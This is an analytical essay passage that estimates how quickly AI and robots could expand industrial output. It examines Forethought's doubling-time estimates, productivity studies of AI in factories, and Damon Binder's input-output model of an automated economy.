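The claim of a billion robots a year also depends on political and commercial assumptions. Carmakers would have to give up a profitable product, which American companies did in the war only when the government made them, and suppliers would have to re-equip at the same time. Superintelligence might persuade everyone to move sooner, as it does in *AI 2027*, but factory data can't test that political assumption.

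The robots would also have to be good enough to create the demand. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, argues in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* that work in the physical world always takes longer than people expect, partly because it needs a lot of capital. His median estimate is that AI will stop needing human workers in 50 years, which seems too slow given the recent pace of AI progress. But his point about capital applies even if the software is ready tomorrow, because investors would still have to pay for thousands of new production lines before the first billion robots could earn anything.

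## AI direction of workers and self-building factories

A very capable AI could raise industrial output before good robots exist by telling human workers what to do. In their May 2025 Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar treat this as the first of three stages. In the second, robots take over manual work, and automated factories build more automated factories. In the third, which they call nanotechnology, tiny machines build almost anything that physics allows.

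Forethought expects AI direction of workers and self-building factories to start later than the rapid improvement of AI software, because robots have far less recorded data to learn from. For an actor whose AI lead lasts three to nine months, AI-directed labour matters most, since it could raise the output of existing factories.

### Tenfold output from human workers

In Forethought's picture, manual workers carry phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones. An AI follows the work, advises each person in real time, improves the process for the whole factory and coordinates people on large projects. The estimated gain has three parts:

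| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3× | top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2× | office workers whose jobs AI has taken switch to manual work |

Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

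The gains from better workers and better-run firms probably overlap. If top firms employ better workers, part of their threefold advantage comes from the workers' skill, and multiplying the two gains would count that skill twice. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) surveyed about 35,000 American factories in 2010 and again in 2015, and found that management accounted for just over 20% of the variation in productivity, and workers' skills for a similar or smaller share.

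That result also suggests that better management alone would give much less than a threefold gain. Top firms may have newer machines or better products, which an AI manager can't supply immediately. Forethought partly allowed for this by choosing as its target a firm two standard deviations above the average instead of three. But if management explains a fifth of the threefold gap, closing that part would multiply productivity by only 3^0.2, or about 1.25. If it explains a fifth of the statistical variance instead, the factor is about 1.6.

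AI might help the average firm manage itself as well as the best. Bloom and colleagues found that 40% of the variation in management was between factories of the same firm, so even companies that know how to run a plant well often fail to spread the method to their other plants. AI might spread it better, since one good AI manager can be in every plant at the same time. There is also an encouraging precedent from 1940 to 1945, when the American government trained managers at firms with war contracts. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2022) studied all 11,575 firms that applied and found lasting gains in performance, which also spread along the trained firms' supply chains.

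Doubling the number of workers would less than double output unless they also had more machines to use. Suppose the number of workers doubles and each becomes 1.5 times as productive, which triples effective labour. On the usual textbook assumption, output with the same machines would rise to only 3^(2/3), or about 2.1, times its original level. Including a gain of 1.25 to 1.6 times from better management brings the total to 2.6 to 3.3 times. As Forethought points out, an AI that managed better than any human could exceed this, but roughly threefold seems a safer estimate than tenfold.

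Even a threefold gain would be very valuable to an actor in a hurry. It would raise American shell production from 36,000 a month to the Army's goal of 100,000 without a new building, if the existing presses and filling lines could keep up.

### Measured effects in factories

The best data on AI in factories shows productivity losses at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined two Census Bureau surveys with records of tens of thousands of American manufacturers. In 2021, factories whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for size, equipment, management and other technology.

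Better-run factories may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide part of the loss. To correct for this, McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers about what held back their use of AI. Plants whose managers didn't mention a lack of AI expertise used more AI, and the method assumes the reasons were unrelated to how well the plants made things. It gives a loss of about 44%, but only for plants whose adoption of AI depended on having that expertise. This estimate is a poor guide to the typical factory, because only 12% of managers named a lack of expertise as an obstacle, and their plants could easily differ from the rest in other ways.

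Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had worked. Plants that used more AI also had more half-finished goods waiting between steps. Early adopters that got through this period grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. McElheran and colleagues don't know exactly when each plant adopted AI, so they can't tell how long the losses lasted, which would matter a lot to an actor with a nine-month lead.

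These surveys predate the generative AI tools that appeared in late 2022, so they are weak evidence about what a much more capable AI could achieve. They are better evidence that changing a working factory disrupts it.

More recent results look better, but they come from the companies involved. Siemens says that a PepsiCo plant making Gatorade raised its throughput by 20% within three months (Blake, 2026, *Manufacturing AI Boosts PepsiCo Output 20%*). The plant used a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the factory in which engineers can test changes. Siemens and Nvidia are also preparing a factory that AI would run. *Окончательное решение остается за человеком* (Леви, 2026) reports that full autonomy is still a goal, although the first tools have been demonstrated at a working plant in Erlangen, Germany.

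Researchers have begun to test AI guidance of manual workers directly, on a very small scale. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026), eight people assembled a product while a camera followed their hands and a screen guided them. They scored higher overall with full guidance than without it, but they were no faster and failed as many steps. Eight people are too few to rule out a useful gain in speed.

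*AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations* (Chavan and Krüger, 2026) describes a system that learns a job from an expert who wears smart glasses and talks through each step. The system then watches another person do the job and suggests what to do next. When the job was taking apart a desktop computer, 76% of its suggestions were right after one demonstration and 84% after four. The test used recorded video and didn't measure whether workers became more productive. The system used a small language model from 2024, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. Processing a 20-minute demonstration took only about an hour, which supports Forethought's view that AI direction could spread quickly.

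*Generative AI at Work* is a larger test, in office work, of whether AI brings average workers closer to the best. It followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less skilled agents gained most, while the best gained little speed and lost a little quality. This matches the pattern Forethought predicts, but 15% is far from a doubling, and the agents' job is mostly typing rather than manual work.

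Hadrian, an American company that makes parts for defence and aerospace, may be the closest example of AI-directed labour in heavy industry. In March 2026 the Navy Secretary, John Phelan, said that its system makes a workforce productive "in 30 days, not years", according to the U.S. Navy. Hadrian (2026) claims only that it designed its software so that people with little factory experience could reach full productivity in 30 days, because the software automates the hardest steps. If this works, it would remove one of the worst problems the wartime aircraft plants faced, which was training hundreds of thousands of new workers.

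### Opening a plant sooner

Hadrian trains workers quickly, but it still expects the first phase of its largest factory to take up to 24 months from the contract to reach full production. The company is converting an existing building, a former railcar plant in Cherokee, Alabama, to make submarine parts, and the plan includes $2.4 billion in private and public money.

Hadrian's smaller factory in Mesa, Arizona, went much faster. In the summer of 2025, the company promised to have it fully operational by January 2026, about six months later (The Auto Channel, 2025). The factory was in production by its opening ceremony on 29 January, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Hadrian Celebrates Ribbon Cutting Of Factory 3 Facility In Mesa* (2026). Tesla's Shanghai car plant took twice as long to deliver its first cars. However, the six months run from the public announcement, so some work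 may have started earlier, and a plant can be in production long before it is fully operational. Nobody has separated the effect of Hadrian's AI from the effects of money and experience.

The clearest reported time saving comes from Wistron, a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers. Wistron used Nvidia's software to simulate a new factory before setting it up, and brought it online in two and a half months instead of the usual five, according to Geo Week News (2024). I-Connect007's *Wistron Uses NVIDIA Omniverse and NVIDIA Modulus* reports a saving of two months, mostly in planning the layout and making adjustments during construction. Both accounts rely on companies with an interest in the product, and the tool was mainly a simulator that human engineers used. If the numbers are right, better planning could cut the usual time by at least two-fifths.

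Claims about other plants are vaguer. The engineering company EDAG helps customers open factories up to three months ahead of schedule, according to Nvidia's *Accelerating Factory Launches and Optimizing Operations With Digital Twins and AI*. In Nvidia's *Pegatron Scales Factory Operations With Visual AI Digital Twins*, an executive at Pegatron, another electronics manufacturer, expects that simulation can cut construction time by 40%.

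AI can make one step of a factory project thousands of times faster without making the whole project much faster. When Wistron designed its new plant in Fort Worth, Texas, an AI model cut the time to simulate conditions in its test rooms from 15 hours to 3.6 seconds, according to Nvidia's *Wistron Accelerates and Scales Advanced Manufacturing of AI Infrastructure*. That is 15,000 times faster, but engineers still had to build the rooms and run real servers in them.

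A simple calculation shows how much the slow steps matter. Suppose a ramp takes 12 months, of which 70% is planning and coordination and 30% is waiting for machines to arrive, concrete to harden and parts to finish their tests. If AI does the planning and coordination ten times faster, the ramp takes

12 × (0.7 ÷ 10 + 0.3) = 0.84 + 3.6 ≈ 4.4 months

The ramp is then 2.7 times faster, not ten times. Instant planning would save less than another month. The result depends mainly on the share of physical waiting:

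| Share of physical waiting | Planning ten times faster | Instant planning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
| 30% | 4.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 6.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 70% | 8.8 months | 8.4 months |

Assembling servers from finished parts probably belongs near the top of this table, while a gearbox or shell plant waiting for special machines probably belongs near the bottom. Todd's guess that superintelligence could speed up a build-up by 2 to 10 times covers almost the table's whole range.

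The formula assumes that the steps follow one another. In practice, builders do some of the planning while they wait for machines, and speeding up that part saves no time. Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that steps without AI may even take longer if nobody reorganises the work around AI. An AI that sent out improved drawings every day could overwhelm the toolmakers, much as design changes to the B-24 bomber delayed production at Willow Run. But AI might also shorten the wait by ordering machines earlier or choosing a design that suits machines already in stock. An attempt to save time by using available machinery failed at the Mesquite shell plant, but better engineering might have caught the problem.

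### Factories that build factories

Because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work, Forethought expects later growth to come from robots that build more robots. A group of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the machines that make those machines, rather than any single robot copying itself. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

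Forethought made two rough estimates of the doubling time with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it. Both are about a year or less.

One estimate divides the value of factories and machines by the value they add in a year. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital:

doubling time ≈ $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

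(The note prints this fraction upside down and has billions in place of trillions, but its answer of about two years is right.)

Forethought then adjusts its estimate of the doubling time. Allowing for the time it takes to build new factories lengthens the estimate, as does including labour, which is roughly half the cost of making physical capital. But automated factories could run day and night, which Forethought thinks more than offsets the effect of labour. Better management by AI might also shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, to between six months and a year.

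Forethought calls construction time a small factor, but it matters more as growth speeds up. A factory that opens today is the product of an earlier, smaller industry. If g is the yearly growth rate, p is the new capital that each dollar of capital produces in a year, and d is the construction delay in years, then

g = p × e^(−g × d)

and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g. The table compares Forethought's simple division with this formula, ignoring wear on the machines.

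| New capital per dollar each year | Simple division | Formula, no delay | Formula, one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.48 (today) | 25 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| $0.96 (2× productivity) | 12 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| $1.93 (4× productivity) | 6 months | 4 months | 10 months |

A one-year delay, about the time Tesla needed in Shanghai, raises Forethought's range from 6–12 months to 10–15 months. About a year is still a reasonable estimate, but less than a year requires either the highest productivity gain or much faster construction.

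A more basic weakness is that American manufacturing doesn't reproduce itself. Much of its output is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used as factory machinery, and it relies on mines, power stations and imports that the $5.4 trillion doesn't include. Damon Binder, whom Forethought thanks for suggesting the approach, has also estimated growth rates from tables of what industries buy from one another.

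The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot does three times as much work by running day and night, and that AI direction doubles that output by making the robot as productive as the best human workers. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that costs $100,000 pays for itself in five months.

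Forethought lengthens this estimate to one to two years for two reasons. First, the $100,000 price covers only the use of existing factory space, but a growing robot population needs new factories. Recovering their cost in one year instead of ten would raise capital costs tenfold, as Shulman described. Second, doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive even if it were possible. Forethought then shortens the estimate to about a year or less, because AI could replace the human office and design work that may account for half of a robot's cost.

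With the factory correction, a robot breaks even with a doubling time of about 14 months if existing plant makes up a quarter of the $100,000, or about 19 months if it makes up half. Both fall within Forethought's range of one to two years.

Still, Forethought is right to give this estimate less weight. A robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while manual labour is scarce, and billions of robots would drive down the price of that labour. A dollar estimate also leaves out whether the robots have the gearboxes, chips and electricity they need to make more robots. Today's humanoids produce far less than six times a human worker's output.

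Growth might be faster at first, because people would help and existing factories could switch to making robots before anyone had to build new ones. But if the stock of robots doubles once a year, it would grow only 1.7-fold during a nine-month AI lead, and the doublings can't begin until robots do most factory work.

### Acceleration through learning

If robots become twice as easy to make, the same robots can make twice as many in the same time, and the growth rate doubles. Forethought expects this to happen after every one to five doublings of the number of robots, based on learning curves from other industries. With the middle value of three and a first doubling time of 12 months, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. The number of robots grows 512-fold in a little over five years, compared with nine years without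 learning.

The same rule, taken literally, gives an infinite number of doublings within six years, so it must fail at some point. Forethought also has no reliable learning curve for robots. The one estimate it found, from the investment firm ARK Invest, is that cost halves with every doubling of production, but ARK gives no raw data. The cost of computer chips fell far faster, halving after only a fifth of a doubling, but Forethought treats chips as an outlier.

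Learning curves also measure cost, and a cheaper factory may take just as long to build. With a one-year construction delay, another tenfold gain in productivity would cut the doubling time only from ten months to about four. The predicted acceleration therefore depends on construction getting faster as well as cheaper. Liberty shipyards greatly shortened the time to build a ship, so faster factory construction isn't far-fetched, but assuming it adds an extrapolation to an already rough estimate.

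Raw materials might slow growth too. Forethought doubts it, because economies have always found substitutes or mined more efficiently. But those economies took decades to double, which left time to open new mines. An industry that doubled every few months would have much less time to adjust.

### Doublings in days

Forethought used biology to estimate how fast the doublings could eventually become. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Flies and rats are the more useful comparison because they have brains and can respond to what they sense. Smaller organisms also tend to reproduce faster, partly because they have more surface area per unit of weight for absorbing material. Forethought concludes that very small machines might double in days or weeks.

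Like the insect example in *AI 2027*, this is evidence only about what physics allows. A rat grows from food that other organisms have turned into proteins and fats, while a robot industry starts from ore and sand. Rats can also only make more rats. Forethought suggests that small machines could multiply first and then build larger, more complex ones under an AI's instructions, but nobody has designed such a machine.

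Forethought also checked whether Earth has room for enough growth to reach such speeds. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the planet could power about 100 trillion humanoids, if each used the 100 watts a human body uses. That is about a billion times as many as companies had made when the note came out. Extending the learning curves over that range gives final doubling times of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on moderate ones and less than a second on the most aggressive. The last figure is absurd, which is a good reason to distrust the other two, since they come from the same extrapolation.

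The one-year estimates start from real factories and prices. Doublings in days depend on inventions that may never work, or that AI might make much sooner than expected. Forethought considers it possible that AI will develop advanced nanotechnology before robot factories spread, in which case growth could be fast from the start. That would greatly increase what an actor with a lead of months could build, but its likelihood can't be estimated from the production record.

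## A growth estimate from industry supply tables

Forethought estimated its one-year doubling time partly from figures for American manufacturing alone, which can't reproduce itself. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has a better method. He uses government tables of what each American industry buys from the others to calculate how fast all these industries together could copy themselves if robots and AI did all the work.

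Binder published the calculation in 2026 as a four-part series that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*. His essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) is a shorter account for general readers. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double about once a year, but today's economy would need several years for its first doubling because it makes too few machines and too little metal.

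### Input-output tables and von Neumann's method

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, records the electricity, ore and machining that the smelters buy. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

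The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs and reinvests everything. Two industries are enough to show the idea. Suppose that making one machine a year takes 1 unit of capital and 0.5 units of power, and that producing one unit of power a year takes 2 units of capital. Capital here just means machines that somebody has already made. An economy that makes M machines a year then needs

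capital = 1 × M + 2 × 0.5 × M = 2M

If every new machine becomes capital, the capital stock of 2M grows by M a year. That is a continuous growth rate of 50% a year, so the stock doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years. No other division of the capital between power stations and machine shops gives faster long-run growth. Putting more of it in power stations would leave some electricity unused, and putting less there would leave some machine shops idle.

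If 5% of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate falls from 50% to 45%. Running the equipment for more hours has a much bigger effect. If every machine works twice as many hours, the same output needs half the capital, and the growth rate before wear rises from 50% to 100%.

For hundreds of industries the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry, and g is the growth rate. A holds the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the replacements for its worn-out capital, and B the capital it needs. Von Neumann's method finds the largest g at which the industries' total output just covers their inputs, replacements and new capital. Only one mix of industries can sustain that rate.

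### The maximum growth rate

Binder applied this method to the American tables for 2017, which he reduced to 398 industries. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and expects it to be able to run robots too. He assumes that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods.

Binder prices a robot at $30,000. Working round the clock, it replaces about four people, and if their labour costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. The robots, and the AI systems that replace office workers, also need computing power. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and Binder estimates that it could replace more than a hundred workers. That number is very uncertain because it comes from an estimate of how much computing power matches a human brain, and the plausible range for that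 estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

The table gives the growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets.

| How long factories run | Free labour | Robots and chips at the expected cost | Ten times the robot and chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Full capacity on existing shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
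| Round the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (10.5 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

With labour costs included, the growth rate is 0.56 a year (doubling every 15 months) if factories run as they do now, and 0.79 a year (doubling every 10.5 months) if they run round the clock with normal stoppages. The last row, 1.26 a year (doubling every 7 months), is a theoretical maximum, because tools wear out and equipment has to cool. Binder expects a robot economy to grow at between 0.79 and 1.26 a year, since robots can change tools and do maintenance faster than people. That range does not yet allow for mining, delays and consumption.

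If factories run as they do now, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time in his results from 15 months to 25. This doesn't support his claim in the essay that even such an increase would not affect growth significantly, though growth would still be far faster than any in economic history.

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17%, basic metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. Data centres would make up 0.5% of output and robot manufacturing only 1.4%, which is why the price of robots matters less than one might expect.

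Binder then takes off more for things that the basic calculation leaves out. These are the results for factories that run round the clock with normal stoppages:

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour only | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and chips | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
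| Some output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

The delays are six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Each delay is the average time between using a material and getting output from it. Builders use materials gradually, so a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Binder cites 168 days for Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which is too short as a start-up delay, but the plant took a year to deliver its first cars, which fits his six-month average well.

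The last row depends on how people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. Binder uses a standard economic model of that choice, but he doubts that any such model applies, because rival countries might reinvest nearly everything to avoid falling behind. In a simpler case from his essay, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 advanced economies, using less detailed tables, and got similar rates. He couldn't find reliable data for China, which makes most of the world's robots. He expects growth would be somewhat faster there, since Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

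### Starting an automated sector from nothing

A maximum growth rate says little about the first few years, when hardly any automated factories exist. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* covers this period, starting with a simple model. Investors put a fixed share of the ordinary economy's output into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Its capital K therefore grows for two reasons:

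yearly increase in K = λK + sY

λ is the von Neumann growth rate, Y the yearly output of the ordinary economy (treated as constant), and s the share of it that investors put in. The term λK is growth from within, and sY is the flow from outside.

If K starts at zero, the solution is

K(t) = (sY ÷ λ) × (e^(λt) − 1)

We can check this by adding the constant sY ÷ λ to K. The sum starts at sY ÷ λ and grows at rate λ, so after t years it is (sY ÷ λ) × e^(λt). Subtracting the constant gives the formula.

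Total output has doubled when the automated sector makes as much as the ordinary economy. If each dollar of yearly output takes κ dollars of capital, this happens when K = κY. Setting the two expressions for K equal, cancelling Y and solving for the time gives

T = (1 ÷ λ) × ln(1 + λκ ÷ s)

About 13% of American GDP goes into physical capital such as buildings and equipment, and Binder takes this as a rough upper limit for s. With λ at 0.6 and κ at 3, roughly the American ratio, the first doubling takes 4.5 years, compared with Binder's figure of about five. The amount of investment matters surprisingly little because s is inside a logarithm. If investors put in 1% of GDP, the first doubling takes 8.7 years, and at 0.1% it takes 12.5. A change in the growth rate has a larger effect than a proportional change in investment. Halving λ to 0.3 lengthens the first doubling from 4.5 years to 6.9.

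By the same formula, an actor would gain little in a short time. After nine months of investment at the full 13%, the automated sector would have capital worth about 12% of a year's GDP and would produce about 4% as much as the ordinary economy. This assumes that each factory starts producing as soon as investors pay for it.

### Why energy takes years and machinery takes months

The simple model treats output as one substance, so it can't show which industries hold the others back, but the two-industry example can. Suppose the economy starts with 10 units of capital in machine-making and 90 in power stations. The power stations produce 45 units of power a year, of which households use 35, machine makers use 5, and 5 are spare. For the first eight months, every new machine can go into machine-making, which doubles in that time while power output stays flat. This uses up the spare power, so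 machine makers can't expand further without new power stations, and their growth slows to the 50% a year found earlier. Power output grows by only about 11% a year at first, because households keep taking 35 units and only machine makers' use grows. It doubles about four years after the start, and again about two years later.

These starting figures are only an illustration, but Binder's full model behaves similarly. It covers 71 groups of industries and finds the best plan for shifting today's economy towards its fastest-growing mix, while household consumption and foreign trade stay at current levels. The planner's choice of final product hardly affects the early years, because over a long enough period the best plan for any product is to build up the fastest-growing mix first and switch to the product at the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem.

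In all the scenarios, output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months. Both industries are now tiny compared with what rapid growth would need, so even a modest shift of resources greatly enlarges them. Construction grows somewhat more slowly, and utilities (mostly electricity) grow slowest because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else uses energy.

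| Time until energy output reaches | Free labour, factories run as now | Labour priced in, factories run as now | Labour priced in, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times today's | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times today's | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Running factories round the clock shortens the first doubling by nearly two years, while making robots and chips free shortens it by only about two months. An AI that could run existing plants longer hours would therefore speed up early growth more than one that made robots cheaper.

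Those times assume that new capital works immediately. With delays, and with factories running round the clock, the first doubling of energy takes this many years:

| Largest share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year average delay | One-year average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder thinks an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic for an automated economy, which makes the first doubling take about four years. If an average delay of half a year corresponds to about a year of construction, the last column describes plants that take two years to build, the usual time in the West. An actor that built at that pace would need more than five years to double its energy output. The second doubling is faster in every case, taking another 2.3 years at 50% reinvestment and a half-year delay.

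The scenario in the top row would also be politically difficult. With no delays, it requires the economy to reinvest more than 60% of its output by the second year and almost 90% by the fourth, while nobody's living standards rise. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. But the model's results don't depend much on such sacrifice. Reinvesting more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

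The model's assumptions are probably most optimistic for power plants. It applies the same delay to every industry, but power projects now often wait years for turbines, permits and grid connections. Binder mentions that investors might also need time to redirect their money, and that early automated construction might be slow. He also says four years could be too long, because the economy will probably have moved some way towards robots and heavy industry by the time AI can do all this work.

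For an actor with an AI lead of three to nine months, the figures for machinery matter more than those for energy, because the actor wants particular machines and can take electricity from other users, as wartime governments took metal from car factories. Machinery output that doubles in months would be useful within that lead, but construction delays affect machinery too, so new capacity would contribute little until near the end of the lead.

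### Robots in the model

In Binder's model, the stock of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth, if factories run round the clock. He compares this with Denain and Rivière's forecast for humanoid output after a surge in demand. The two estimates are broadly compatible for the first few years, but they aren't equally good evidence about robots.

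Denain and Rivière counted gearboxes, motors and sensors. Binder's tables had no robot industry, so he estimated the inputs to robot factories by averaging those of the machinery, electronics, car and electrical equipment industries. His model therefore assumes that the supply of precision gearboxes can grow as easily as the supply of machinery in general. A table of 71 industries is also too broad to show a shortage of a single product, such as the wartime shortage of aluminium forgings or a shortage of lithography machines for AI chips.

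Robot numbers grow slowly because Binder's planner builds only as many robots as the growing economy can use, and it has better uses for the remaining steel and machine tools. The slow growth is therefore consistent with the claim that car factories could make a billion robots a year.

### Why old buildings and machines help little

America has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in shops, offices, hospitals and homes. Part 2 tests whether tearing down or refitting some of this would speed up the transition. Binder lets the planner recover a fraction of the value of each structure or machine and use it as a supply of construction work, machinery or electronics. Even when this fraction is unrealistically high, the energy doubling comes only a few months sooner.

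Most existing capital is used to make things that people need, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards. Most of the capital that a fast-growing economy would not need is housing and similar property, which is poorly suited to use as factories. Binder also tried letting households put off buying durable goods such as cars and appliances, but the effect was negligible because these goods are less than 2% of consumption.

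This result covers the whole economy, but refitting could still matter for a single product, such as robots. Car-making is 1.8% of American output, and robots would be 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix. By value, the car industry is large enough to supply the robots such an economy needs, if it can make the parts.

### Different methods of production

Binder next let production methods change, but only to ones that factories use now or have used in the past. Some simple changes remove the offices, lunches, payroll departments and truck cabs that a company with no human workers doesn't need. These raise the growth rate to 0.88 a year even with construction delays, and he is most confident about this step.

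Cheap labour leads to other changes. By his estimate, a robot and its computing cost about 8% of a human wage, so a factory could use more labour and fewer specialised machines. It could also buy cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible part of the total stock for almost all its life, and the materials that made it durable would have been better used to build more machines. Adding these changes, and bringing average plants closer to the best ones, gives a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41 a year, or a doubling in about six months. The upper figure is weakly supported because the AI model Claude estimated how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made, without supporting measurements.

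With free labour, the American economy of 1947 would have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Since 1947, companies have replaced workers with machines, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed for each ton of steel. An old steel mill with fifty workers may therefore be a better model for a robot economy than a modern one with five. Binder had a computer choose the cheapest method for each product from the tables for five years between 1947 and 2017, covering the 97 industries where he thought a comparison made sense. Combined with most of the earlier changes, this gives a growth rate of up to 1.84 a year.

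Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The evidence is weaker towards the top of that range. A modern factory can't always use a 1947 process, since products have changed and the firms that built the old equipment may be gone. These rates also apply to an economy that has already reached its best mix, so his estimate of about four years for the first doubling doesn't shrink in proportion. He hasn't recalculated that estimate with the new methods.

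### How fast energy can reproduce itself

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* looks for a physical limit on growth using energy payback time, which is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than a tenth a day, even if nothing else limits its growth.

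Binder also calculates a payback time for each industry, counting everything the industry buys from its suppliers. With present technology, energy has the longest payback times, at 41 days for oil and gas and 30 days for electricity. Machine tools take 29 days, and iron and steel take 18. If the economy switched entirely to electricity from solar farms like today's, the power industry's payback time would rise to about 19 months. The maximum growth rate for the whole economy would then fall from 1.15 a year to 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months.

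Today's solar farms take so long to generate the energy used to build them because their owners want them to last 25 years. Binder sketches a system built to last one year, with thin panels, light wiring and batteries that release energy by rusting iron. It would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days, even if it sent the power 1,000 km. Including the factories that make the system and the time each step takes, he estimates that energy supply could double in nine to 23 days, depending on the design. Long waits for transport between steps would raise this to about a month.

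These are limits on energy supply alone, not forecasts for the economy. They depend on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on decades of engineering progress, which AI might speed up. Binder also acknowledges that robot and chip production could be harder to speed up than energy production because the supply chains are long. Even if energy were free, his model of present technology would grow at a rate of only about 1.5 per year, because steel and machine tools would then limit it.

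### Tasks that resist automation

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine arguments against the idea that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, including regulation and production bottlenecks. Many economists give most weight to the argument that if production requires every task, the few tasks that still depend on people will limit total output.

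Historical evidence gives this some support. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if the machines doing the already automated tasks had kept improving. Improving those machines was evidently a poor substitute for automating more tasks.

Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks can do the ones that remain. If humans are still needed for one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, and by then AI will probably have learned those tasks too. This is a good answer for the long run, but it assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. If the last task is installing chipmaking equipment, as at TSMC's Arizona plant, former office workers won't help much in the first year, however many there are.

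Cunningham replies more bluntly in *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft, that if human work is still a bottleneck, AGI hasn't arrived. That is true by his definition, which requires AI to do every task that people can, including physical ones, so the disagreement becomes about when such AI will exist.

### Scarce metals and oil

Rapid growth would use up the best ores, so companies would have to dig more rock for each ton of metal. Part 1 allows for this by raising the capital that mines need. Over the first several doublings, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital per ton, and iron mines about 1.5 times. This lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is around 1% of the economy.

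Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. Miners now work ore with about 0.5% copper. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large they would be working ore with about 0.15%, close to the point where the metal no longer forms separate grains and extracting it takes at least a hundred times the energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though the wiring would be bulkier. The panels in the short-lived solar power system would exhaust the known reserves of caesium and iodine after a few doublings of world power output.

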